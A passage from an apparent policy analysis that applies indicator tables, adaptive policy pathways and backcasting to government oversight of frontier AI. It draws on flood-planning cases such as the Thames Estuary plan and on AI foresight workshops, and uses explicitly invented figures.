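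OpenAI proposes measuring progress with perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Its advantage over METR's tasks is that developers can always find more text to predict. But it is a very indirect sign of danger, since nobody knows how far perplexity would have to fall before a harmless model became a capable hacker. РБК-Україна notes that, even in OpenAI's proposal, intelligence scores do not guarantee that people can control a system.

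### Automatic responses or filed plans

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as tripwires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In their view, thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They offer a table of indicators instead, which this is a shortened version of:

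| Domain | What to watch | What the evidence would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| R&D automation | The share of AI research tasks that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, depth of adoption and national statistics | How far economic change lags behind capability |
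| Compute investment | The cost of training, and whether extra computing power still brings gains | Whether current methods face diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national security evaluations | Whether models can carry out operations as well as describe them |

The table has no trigger values. It is meant to give officials a shared vocabulary and to link each observation to a dispute among experts. This is compatible with the reassessment triggers that Sarma and colleagues also recommend, because the response to those triggers is to think again, which is rarely a mistake.

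The table's record of current conditions was out of date within months, which supports their preference for continuous assessment. Early in 2026 they wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI had designated Astra Critical for roughly that ability. But this speed is also a reason to prepare responses in advance, since officials who wait for each new assessment before discussing their options may always be responding to the previous model.

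In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Mengesha argues for preparation of that kind and proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file if-then plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a system.

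In experiments on climate cooperation, players contributed much less to preventing a catastrophe when they did not know its exact threshold. Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubt that the others would act. Developers and governments face similar doubts about AI, and the registry might reduce them by letting participants see each other's plans, even while they disagree about the odds. It could start small, with one country, a few willing participants and regular exercises.

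Mengesha acknowledges that it could also fail because organisations might file impressive plans that they have no intention or ability to carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. He suggests having companies post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their declared triggers were met. Bonds would make the promises more credible, but they would also bring back the defect of Anthropic's old pledge, because a company with money at stake would prefer triggers that are never met. The authority would need to set minimum triggers and have a third party measure whether they had been met.

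The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the objection to tripwires applies mainly to automatic action, and a filed plan can leave the final decision to people who know the circumstances. They still differ on how much to promise beforehand. The right amount probably depends on how often the trigger will be wrong and how hard the action is to undo.

Under triggered regulation, a first alarm could automatically trigger extra testing and a short delay to a model's release. A confirmed alarm would bring in the stricter rules after 30 days unless Parliament voted to stop them. Legislators could still block a mistaken response, but they would have to do so openly and before the deadline.

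## Adaptive pathways: planning the order and timing of decisions

Triggered regulation switches once, from reporting duties to stricter rules. A real government would probably have to change its AI rules several times, and each change could make the next one easier, slower or impossible. Adaptive pathways are a way to plan this series of changes. Planners work out how long each action will be good enough, what could replace it and when work on the replacement has to begin. They then look for a first step that keeps useful later steps available.

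### Plans that expect to change

Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) argued that when many futures are plausible, there may be no fixed policy that does well in all of them. They proposed policies that change as new information settles some of the uncertainty, an approach planners now call dynamic adaptive planning. An earlier RAND draft, *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), already combined monitoring and triggers with limits on how long the original analysis stays valid.

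The method grew out of assumption-based planning and keeps its signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. The government also prepares its response to each trigger, and Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) sort these responses into four types in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. The examples here are illustrative:

| Response | Purpose | Example under triggered regulation |
|---|---|---|
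| Defensive | Protect the plan without changing it | Clarify a reporting duty that companies have misread |
| Corrective | Adjust the plan | Lower a capability threshold |
| Capitalising | Use an opportunity | Adopt a cheap new test that finds dangers earlier |
| Reassessment | Redo the analysis | Start again after downloadable models become the main source of harm |

Dynamic adaptive planning gives little help with ordering actions or with deciding whether to hedge against a problem now or wait for a trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore combined it with a method for mapping sequences of actions and named the result dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

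### Tipping points and sell-by dates

The central idea is an action's tipping point, the condition beyond which the action no longer meets its objective and planners need a different one. The term is unrelated to climate tipping points. A flood wall reaches its tipping point when the storm tide it has to stop rises above the top of the wall. That height is the same in every future, but the date when the water reaches it varies. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the action's sell-by date.

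In outline, planners then do the following:

1. They state the objective precisely enough to recognise failure.
2. They find the tipping point of the current policy and of each alternative.
3. They estimate when each future reaches those tipping points.
4. They link each action to those that could follow it, and remove sequences that make no sense.
5. They compare the costs and side effects of the remaining routes.
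6. They decide what to do now, what to do to keep later options open, and what to monitor.

An adaptive pathways map looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with transfer stations where planners can switch to another line. A line that stops without a usable transfer is a dead end. The dates of the tipping points only have to be roughly right, such as "in about 50 years, and between 40 and 60".

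Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They expected the current policy to suffice for about 30 years. Raising the lake's level by 10 centimetres in spring would work until 2050–2060 with the existing infrastructure, and raising it by 60 centimetres would work until 2070–2090. A rise of 1.1 metres would last beyond 2100, but it makes no sense as a first step because it is expensive, may prove unnecessary and can be done later, though only if the government restricts building along the shore in the meantime.

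The researchers also drew the pathways that people with different values would prefer. Some wanted the state to control water levels, some wanted farming to adapt to nature, and others trusted markets and new crops. All of them could accept more efficient water use as a first step. Finding a shared first step is also attractive in AI policy, where people who disagree about long-term goals may still agree on the next year's work.

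The dates were much less certain than they look on the map, because the team had no fast model of the area and relied largely on expert judgement. Newer model results suggested that the current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues also observe that policymakers sometimes keep targets vague, and without a precise target nobody can say when an action has stopped working.

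### The Thames Estuary plan

The best-known working example is a plan to protect London from tidal flooding up to 2100. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. The plan covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against storm tides. It assumed 90 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

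The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds. The current deadlines come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Action | Threshold | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | Water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 5.24 m at Southend | 2040 | 2040 |
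| Raise the upstream defences | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | None: the date allows time to build | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | Water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 6.5 m at the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2100 | 2090 |

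The thresholds and wall heights stay fixed, and only the dates change. The agency brings a deadline forward if the sea rises faster than expected, and can save money by waiting if it rises more slowly.

Two of the changes hold lessons for other fields. The upstream deadline moved 15 years earlier even though sea levels were rising about as fast as the plan had assumed. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) links the earlier date to more frequent use of the barrier, and the planners had not forecast the resulting wear well. Every closure leaves less time for maintenance, and the Environment Agency had also begun closing the barrier against river floods, which it was not built for. The agency plans to stop closing it for smaller river floods from 2035.

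The Environment Agency moved the decision on the barrier ten years earlier, although the deadline for the barrier itself did not change. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need the extra time. The agency now allows 30 years between choosing a design and having the barrier in operation.

In 2012 two designs looked best, but a later review found that the costs and benefits of the alternatives had moved much closer together, so all of them remain available. The drawback of keeping them all open is that, until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for each one in an area where demand for land is very high.

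The agency may have less time than it thinks. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* relays a Financial Times report from August 2026 that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because heavy use has worn it out and got in the way of repairs. This account is second-hand, and the agency's own page still gave 2070 in December 2025. But if the report is right and the work still takes 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030. Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953.

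### Two methods on one river

Robust decision making finds the conditions in which a strategy fails but does not specify the order in which to fix its weaknesses. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) applied both methods to the Waas, the hypothetical Dutch river also used to compare robustness measures.

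For robust decision making, they first simulated 5,000 futures, each a century long, without any new policy. In 972 of them, flood damage exceeded €50 billion, which counted as a failure. One combination of conditions, severe climate change together with urban growth, covered 91 per cent of the failures, and 90 per cent of the futures with that combination were failures. After further rounds of repair and search, the researchers arrived at a signpost, the number of days with low river flow, averaged over 30 years. Under the final plans, the government raises the dikes to a moderate standard and moves to a stricter one only if low flows indicate severe climate change.

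A genetic algorithm searched for pathways by testing 1,000 sequences of up to three actions in 200 futures each, and kept 11. The resulting map showed how long each first action would be enough. Moderately higher dikes would be enough for 50 to 75 years, but small or medium-sized side channels for the river would be enough for only a few years. An early flood alarm was useful only if urban areas shrank.

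| | Robust decision making | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Strategies tested | 14 | 1,000 |
| Result | One line of improvement, ending in an adaptive plan | 11 routes with different costs and risks |
| What only this method showed | Which combination of conditions causes failure, and so what to monitor | How long each action lasts, and what can follow it |

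Raising the dikes to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years was the only solution that appeared in both analyses. But when Kwakkel and colleagues scored the plan from robust decision making by the same measures as the 11 pathways, none of the pathways beat it on every measure.

The methods also differed in timing. In the pathways analysis, the next action started only if a flood of a set severity had occurred in the previous five years, whereas the low-flow signpost provided a warning before the damage. The researchers chose to wait for a flood, which the pathways method does not require, but the difference resembles that between an incident trigger and a capability threshold for AI.

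The comparison is limited because it covers only one invented river, and its authors helped create the pathways method. The wider search also came from the algorithm, which analysts could use with other methods. Kwakkel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, which seems right for AI too. In the invented example of scenario discovery, triggered regulation failed mainly when progress was fast and warning was short. A pathway map would show how early the government has to prepare for that combination.

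### A small pathway map for AI oversight

Suppose a government wants to learn of a model's dangerous capabilities before its public release. It can rely on voluntary testing by companies, require external audits, or require a licence to develop frontier AI. Its signpost is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. All figures below are illustrative assumptions.

Voluntary testing suffices until the measured task length has grown eightfold, perhaps because competition by then makes thorough testing too costly for companies to volunteer. Audits suffice until it has grown 64-fold. An audit law takes 18 months from first draft to first audit, and a licensing system takes 30 months. As in the timing test for triggered regulation, k doublings of d months each leave d × k months. If the replacement takes L months to prepare, work on it must begin within

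d × k − L months.

Eightfold growth is three doublings and 64-fold growth is six, which gives these dates, counted from today:

| | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing stops being enough | 12 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| Work on the audit law must begin | 6 months ago | In 3 months | In 18 months |
| Audits stop being enough | 24 months | 42 months | 72 months |
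| Work on licensing must begin | 6 months ago | In 12 months | In 42 months |

In the first two columns, a minister who asks for more evidence before starting is therefore already making a decision. In three months, the latest the government can start in the middle column and still have audits on time, the task length would have grown by 68 per cent in the fast future, 35 per cent in the middle one and 19 per cent in the slow one. A noisy test could easily fail to distinguish these. If the government starts on the audit law today, the audits arrive 6 months late in the fast future, 3 months early in the middle one and 18 months early in the slow one. Being early mostly costs money, so starting now looks sensible unless audits do more harm than they appear to.

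No single task length can serve as the trigger for drafting the law. If preparation takes 18 months and task length doubles every 12 months, work has to start 1.5 doublings before the tipping point. If task length doubles every 4 months, work has to start 4.5 doublings before it. A better trigger is the estimated time left before the tipping point, which officials update whenever the measured pace changes.

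In the fast future, audits that start in month 18 are enough for only six months. A licensing system that the government begins today arrives in month 30, six months after audits stop being enough. Passing the two laws one after the other would take even longer. The government could instead pass one law that requires audits at once and licences when a threshold is crossed, which is a form of triggered regulation. Early licensing goes straight to the last line on the map, but under these assumptions, a government that wants licences in 12 months should have begun 18 months ago.

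Switching costs affect the choice of route. Suppose setting up audits costs 30 units, licensing from scratch costs 60, and licensing after audits costs 35, because the inspectors and test methods already exist. If the government ends up needing licences, starting with audits costs 65 units in total, 5 more than licensing from the start. If it never needs them, it has spent 30 units instead of 60. On set-up costs alone, starting with audits is cheaper on average as long as the chance of needing licences is below 86 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm that audits might fail to prevent, which could easily outweigh the savings.

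The map also has a dead end. Companies might offer voluntary testing in return for a legal guarantee of no new duties for five years. Voluntary testing stops being enough within three years even in the slow future, so the guarantee would block the transfer to audits in all three futures.

### Can a method for rising seas handle AI?

Sea level at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, according to the ten-year monitoring review in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Officials can measure that with a gauge. *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out the agency's schedule, which is to check its indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. Over the five years between checks, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold if it doubled every 12 months, and almost 33,000-fold if it doubled every 4 months. The agency published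 its first updated plan in April 2023 instead of 2022, as it had intended. That delay hardly matters for a wall with a 2050 deadline, but in the fast AI future, a delay of four months would use up a third of the time that voluntary testing has left.

A single new model could also push AI past a tipping point, raising the task length from well below the limit of voluntary testing to well above it. The signpost may also stop working, as METR's tests did at task lengths of about 16 hours.

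The contrast with water planning is less sharp than it first seems. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that natural variation can hide changes in floods and droughts for a long time, and they prefer to monitor things that change gradually, such as land use and sea level. Spending on computing power might be a comparable signpost for AI. It is easier to track than capabilities, but less directly tied to the danger. The Thames planners were also surprised by how often they used the barrier. The speed of AI development seems to me the stronger part of the objection, because it takes away the time to adjust after such surprises.

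Politics is a separate difficulty. A prepared option can lapse when a new minister drops the draft law, the trained auditors leave for better-paid jobs, or someone builds on the land. Haasnoot and colleagues see it as a strength that their method shows how long a decision can wait when political conditions are unfavourable, but a reluctant government could use the same information to justify doing nothing until the last possible month. They also advise having plans ready for moments when support is high, such as a dry year. A serious AI incident might create such a moment, but by then the audits would already be late.

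Legislators can reduce both problems by granting a power to adjust rules in advance. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can change that threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

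If the government in the example had a similar power to order audits, and using it took 6 months instead of 18, it could wait 6, 15 or 30 months before starting, depending on the future. Even the fast future would then be manageable. But a standing power covers only what legislators thought of when they granted it. The Commission's power to move the threshold for systemic risk, for example, does not allow it to introduce licences.

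California built a yearly review into its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature still has to make any change. A yearly review makes it harder to forget the question, and it would keep up reasonably well with a task length that doubles every 12 months. If the length doubled every 4 months, it would grow eightfold between reviews, and voluntary testing in the example could go from adequate to inadequate in that time. Legislators could avoid this by requiring an extra review whenever the measured length has doubled since the last review.

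## Backcasting: reasoning back from a chosen future

Unlike adaptive pathways, which start from today's policy, backcasting starts from a desired future. It suits goals that nobody expects to reach by carrying on as now.

The method comes from an argument about energy. In 1976 the American physicist Amory Lovins criticised the usual practice of forecasting demand and building enough power stations to meet it. He described a "soft" energy future, with efficient use and renewable sources, and asked what would lead to it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Analysts using it set policy goals, then determine how a country could meet them. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed the method for environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years.

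In 1996 the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg described when backcasting fits. He listed five conditions:

- The problem is complex and affects many parts of society.
- Small adjustments will not solve it.
- The dominant trends are part of the problem.
- Much of the harm falls on people outside the market transactions that cause it.
- The period is long enough, and the subject broad enough, to leave real room for choice.

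Mander et al. (2008) cite Dreborg in a study of UK energy scenarios and argue that problems like climate change need responses that move society away from its long-term trends. AI arguably meets the first four conditions. For example, competition between developers is a trend that many people want to change, and an accident could harm people who never bought the product. AI less clearly meets the last condition, a long time horizon, because Robinson had decades in mind, whereas some forecasters expect AI to automate most coding before 2030.

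### From the goal to the first action

Versions of the method differ in detail, but most include these steps:

1. State the goal and the constraints on how to reach it.
2. Describe the end state, meaning how things work once the goal holds.
3. Work back to its preconditions.
4. Date each precondition.
5. Test whether the route is feasible.
6. Name the first actions.

Planners also have to describe the present, and the best time to do so varies. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, compare several versions of backcasting and favour stating the broad goal, then studying the current system, then filling in the details of the end state. Otherwise planners may design an end state that has no connection to the current system.

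The researchers applied this to Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. The goal was to run the region entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. This excluded imported biomass, because growing it can damage land elsewhere. On existing trends, the region's energy demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, but its renewable sources could supply only about 129, so the region could meet the goal only by saving energy. With every efficiency measure the researchers identified, demand would fall to 75 petajoules. Backcasting therefore led them to look for ways to prevent the projected rise in demand, whereas a conventional planner might have tried to meet it.

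The region had little formal authority over energy, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan. A government with a goal for AI is in a similar position if most developers are abroad.

### Forecasts, roadmaps and theories of victory

Damsø and colleagues distinguish between studies of what will happen, what can happen and how to reach a target. Backcasting belongs to the last group, along with two approaches that people often confuse with it. The table applies each approach to the independent testing of AI systems.

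| Approach | General question | Question about testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | What will probably happen? | How likely are regulators to test all frontier AI by 2035? |
| Scenario planning | What could happen? | What would testing involve if two foreign companies owned the frontier? |
| Road-mapping | When do we take each step we have agreed on? | When does each testing laboratory open? |
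| Backcasting | What has to come first for the goal to hold? | Which powers, people and tests must exist before 2035? |
| Theory of victory | How could the world avoid catastrophe? | Would universal testing be enough, and if not, what else is needed? |

A roadmap usually starts from present capabilities and a route its users accept. Backcasting can also produce a roadmap, but only after planners have asked whether the route leads to the goal.

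A theory of victory also starts from an end state, but a minimal one, in which the risk of an AI catastrophe is low and stays low. People can share this aim while disagreeing about how to divide the wealth AI produces. Each of the three global strategies compared earlier (cooperative development, strategic advantage and a moratorium) could be the core of a theory of victory. A theory built on a moratorium, for instance, would need to cover how states detect violations, what happens when a state cheats, and what eventually makes it safe to resume development.

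A country could license every developer on its territory and still suffer from a system built elsewhere, so early licensing is not a theory of victory. A national government could use a theory of victory to check whether the goal of its backcast is too modest. But most of the steps in a theory of victory are outside any one government's control.

### What backcasting does about deep uncertainty

Backcasting helps most with disputed probabilities, one of the three parts of deep uncertainty, because planners ask what a goal requires rather than what is likely. One official may put the chance of universal testing by 2035 at 5 per cent and another at 60, but they can agree that it would require trained testers. Disputes over values come up at the start, when the group chooses its goal. If the group cannot agree on one, it has to run several backcasts.

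People using backcasting can still disagree about cause and effect. For example, the claim that testers need access to unreleased systems depends on assumptions about how testing works and how developers behave. If those assumptions are wrong, this precondition may be unnecessary, or there may be another that nobody listed.

A finished backcast is also only a route that would work if every step went to plan. Planners need to test separately whether it would survive shocks, such as a change of government or a sudden advance in AI. They can run it through a set of scenarios, or list its load-bearing assumptions and set a signpost for each. They can also build in slack. Damsø and colleagues' design for 2050 produced more energy than Zealand needed, so the region could trade some efficiency for flexibility if something went wrong.

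### Who chose the goal?

Groups in Europe and the United States have tried backcasting on AI since 2022, and the exercises differ most in where the goal came from.

In Hungary, a panel of AI experts from business, universities and civil society chose its own future to reason back from. Over two one-day workshops in the summer of 2022, participants wrote headlines from an ideal future, agreed on a common vision and set goals for 2060. They then listed the steps those goals would require by 2050, 2040 and 2025. Researchers turned the discussion into a map of causes and effects, published in 2024.

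The 12 participants in the RAND and Long Run Institute workshop included business leaders, financiers, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Lempert and colleagues report that the group had no shared idea of what a good future with AI would look like, so the organisers wrote or adapted two as goals, both set in 2045. In *Rising Choir*, an AI tool gathers billions of people's opinions for direct democracy, and humanoid robots do over 95 per cent of daily tasks. In *The Singularis*, AI-enhanced and unenhanced humans live together and work ten hours a week.

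*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day exercise by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, in which 21 experts built scenarios for 2045. The organisers picked two of the scenarios and asked which policies would give Europe a strong AI sector in each. Aires Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that the participants "were not working with a desired future" and found this difficult. The exercise is better described as working back from a policy aim under conditions that the planners could not change.

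The non-profit Foresight Institute published two pathways in 2025 without favouring either. In the *Tool AI* pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people and rarely act on their own. The *d/acc* pathway, named for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, relies on many independent groups and on technologies that protect people. According to the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, both run to 2035 and are starting points for stress-testing, not predictions.

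| Exercise | People | Goal | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian panel | AI experts, all but one of them men | Written by the panel | 2060 |
| RAND and Long Run Institute | 12 participants, most with earlier ties to the organisers | Two, supplied by the organisers | 2045 |
| CEPS | 21 experts, six of them from CEPS | One policy aim, in two fixed futures | 2045 |
| Foresight Institute | Two authors, with interviews or feedback from 26 people | Two pathways, neither preferred | 2035 |

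Participants who are given a goal can spend much of their time questioning it. At the RAND workshop, the Rising Choir group spent most of the morning debating whether its future was plausible. The Singularis group did work out a route to its future, in which patients with chronic diseases demand AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. In an earlier RAND project on ending road deaths in the United States, participants were already committed to the goal when they arrived. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future AI workshops let participants write their own scenarios, even if this takes a second day.

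Choosing a goal freely brings a different problem, because a group that agrees easily on an ideal may not include anyone who would question it. The Hungarian panel wanted the knowledge of how AI works to be open source and available to anyone, so that a few companies could not control it. But in the UK's Open Frontier scenario, criminals use freely available models. The panel also never mentioned EU regulation, although every member was European and the AI Act was already in draft.

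### What the exercises found

The RAND workshop tested adding history to backcasting, because Lempert and colleagues worried that AI might change society so much that people could not imagine the result. In the morning, each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI came to serve humanity, and a journalist interviewed the group in that role. Over lunch, historians from the Long Run Institute presented three cases: machines that displaced workers, the slow spread of technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th century. The groups then revised their routes.

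The afternoon discussions were broader. The Rising Choir group turned from criticising its scenario to asking how institutions founded in the 20th century would have to change. The Singularis group discussed how governments could regulate a fast-moving industry when most of the experts work for it. Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped, but they did not formally evaluate this, and the groups might have widened their discussion on a second attempt anyway. The organisers suggest running several workshops, some with the historical material and some without.

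CEPS's two futures made a more useful comparison because they shared an aim but had different conditions. In one, companies lead research, AI advances exponentially and automates much work, and countries coordinate their rules. In the other, governments lead research, AI advances slowly and mostly assists workers, and countries set their own rules. Both groups recommended public support for computing infrastructure and training, so these are better candidates for early action than measures that only one group proposed.

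In the faster future, participants also sorted their ideas by difficulty. Tax incentives for retraining looked fairly easy, worker representation harder, and large-scale redistribution of the gains from AI hardest. Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that the policies that seem most necessary are often the ones existing institutions are least able to carry out. Participants doubted that governments could act before workers lost their jobs, or that the public would trust them to do it. The slower future allowed more time but needed steady public funding over many years, which elected governments rarely maintain.

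Participants in both the RAND and CEPS exercises therefore saw weak public institutions as the main obstacle. This is some evidence that a government should build up its own expertise early, but it isn't strong, because many of the participants work in or around public policy and may tend to see institutions as the answer.

Unlike the other exercises, the Foresight Institute's included a way to check the route as time passes. The institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about milestones on each pathway, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. Planners can use such forecasts to see which precondition people consider least likely, and so where the route most needs work. They could also take steps from both pathways. In the Future of Life Institute interview *How we keep humans in control of AI with Beatrice Erkers* (2025), Erkers, who helped write the pathways,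 discusses how to combine them and the trade-off between safety and speed.

### What experts want and what they expect

A Policy Delphi can measure how far a desired future is from the expected one. It is a survey in several rounds that brings out experts' disagreements and does not push them towards consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts on AI governance between April and June 2024. The experts rated statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for how likely they were and once for how desirable. These are the average ratings for some of them:

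| Statement | Likely | Desirable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global treaties or bodies for AI exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | +1.47 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 | +1.32 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | +0.68 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | +0.65 |
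| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 | −2.51 |

The experts wanted global rules and citizen panels but did not expect to get them, which makes both natural subjects for backcasting. The gap between what they expected and what they wanted was largest for governments falling behind, which they expected but did not want. Any plan for reaching those two goals has to account for that.

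The ratings are a rough guide, because only about 21 people answered each of these questions and a desirability score does not reflect what anyone would give up. When Ojanen and colleagues asked the experts to rank five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last. A backcast would reveal such trade-offs earlier, because the planners would have to find the money, time and legal powers for each precondition.

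The experts were clearer about what makes regulation last. Of six factors, they rated sufficient resources for enforcement highest, at an average of 4.44 out of 5. Of those who answered, 80 per cent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, though only three of the 29 experts came from industry.

### A goal for 2035

Suppose a government in the UK's position adopts the goal that, from 1 January 2035, nobody deploys a frontier AI system in the country without independent tests that a regulator can act on. "Deploys" covers foreign systems on sale in the country as well as domestic ones. "Independent" means the developer can neither choose nor dismiss the testers. A regulator can act on a test if the result arrives before deployment and the law lets the regulator refuse deployment. The government also wants to meet this goal without stopping research.

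In the end state, a developer submits a finished system, testers spend some weeks on it, and the regulator approves it, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The developer can appeal to a court.

The table works back from there. The durations are invented.

| Precondition | In place by | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and testers have rehearsed for a year on real systems | January 2035 | 12 months | January 2034 |
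| Regulator can stop a deployment, and the power has survived a court challenge | January 2034 | 30 months | July 2031 |
| Enough independent testers exist, with tests good enough to justify a refusal | January 2034 | 36 months | January 2031 |
| Testers can examine unreleased systems, including foreign ones | January 2031 | 24 months | January 2029 |
| Developers report which frontier systems they are building | January 2029 | 12 months | January 2028 |

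In this plan, reporting, access, training and rehearsal happen one after another and take 84 months in total. Counting from October 2026, the government has 15 months before it must begin. Politicians would probably argue most about the power to stop a deployment, but that can wait until 2031. The first steps are to draft the reporting duty and open talks with the countries where the developers are based.

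The three example strategies meet these preconditions to different degrees. The verdicts are invented too.

| Precondition | Early licensing | Triggered regulation | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Met: a condition of the licence | Met: the duty starts now | Partly met: companies decide what to report |
| Access | Met, if the licence requires it | Met only after a threshold is crossed | Partly met: companies can withdraw it |
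| Testers | Needs separate funding | Needs separate funding | Partly met: companies may pay testers, who then depend on them |
| Power to stop a deployment | Met | Met only after a threshold is crossed | Not met |
| Rehearsal | Met | Possible only once the rules apply | Possible with the companies' consent |

Voluntary commitments cannot reach the goal, because a regulator with no power to refuse cannot act on test results. Access may also be unreliable. One expert in Ojanen and colleagues' study complained that developers in the UK had promised early access for testing but not provided it.

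Early licensing can reach the goal, but it needs testers as well as a law. If licences begin next year and the testers are not ready until 2034, the regulator will spend several years approving systems on the developers' own evidence. Triggered regulation has the right first step, but its stricter rules may not start in time. If no system crosses a threshold before 2034, the government will miss its goal, although the failure may then do little harm. The government could avoid this by having the rules take effect when a system first crosses a threshold or in January 2031, whichever comes first.

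The next step is to stress-test the route. If a new government suspended the work for 18 months, the delay would use up the 15 months of slack and the goal would slip to April 2035, which is tolerable. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts from 2029, two years before the testers begin their training, so the government could meet every deadline and still be far too late. In the Open Frontier scenario, users download models directly, so there may be no company for the regulator to refuse.

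The government could save time by having testers start training immediately on models that anyone can download, while officials work on reporting and access. The 36 months of training would then overlap with the other 36 months. If work began in January 2027, the rehearsal could end in January 2031, four years early. This assumes that skills learned on downloadable models transfer fully to the most capable ones, which is optimistic, but even a partial gain would be worth having. January 2031 would still be too late in Take-Off, so the government would also need interim protection, such as an emergency power to suspend a system. In Open Frontier, the government would have to change the goal itself, for instance to cover whoever first releases a model.

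### Disputed goals, single routes and absent opponents

Critics object that backcasting takes agreement on a goal for granted, although people disagree about what AI should be for. Whoever sets the goal has settled much of that argument before planning begins. Lempert and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the ideal future, but reply that describing several ideal futures can help identify near-term policies compatible with many of them.

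The testing example gives this reply some support. People who want a moratorium and people who want AI to spread safely and quickly both need to know who is building frontier systems, so both could support a reporting duty. But people who want different futures may agree only on the early steps. The Hungarian panel wanted open-source AI, and a government that restricts the release of dangerous models cannot fully satisfy that panel. At that point the parties have to bargain or vote, and a longer backcast will not help them.

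Another objection is that backcasting makes a single route look inevitable. People who write a history of 2045 have to explain how each event led to the next, and a good explanation makes the outcome seem more likely than it is. As with any detailed scenario, the whole is less likely than any one of its parts. If each of the five preconditions for testing had an 80 per cent chance of being met on time, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all five on time would be about 33 per cent.

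Defenders of backcasting answer that planners can work back along more than one route. If two independent routes each have a 33 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55 per cent. The government could, for example, negotiate mutual recognition of another country's tests in case its own testers are late. Organisers can also ask participants explicitly about setbacks. One question at the RAND workshop was which surprises had helped or hindered the journey to 2045. These replies seem adequate if planners act on them, but a one-day workshop will usually produce one route per group.

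The objection that opponents of the goal are missing from the exercise is harder to answer. Most of the RAND participants already had ties to the organisers, and few industry experts answered the Policy Delphi. Someone who rejects the goal has little reason to spend a day planning for it. But opponents will affect whether the plan succeeds, by lobbying against the reporting duty, challenging the regulator in court or moving a company abroad.

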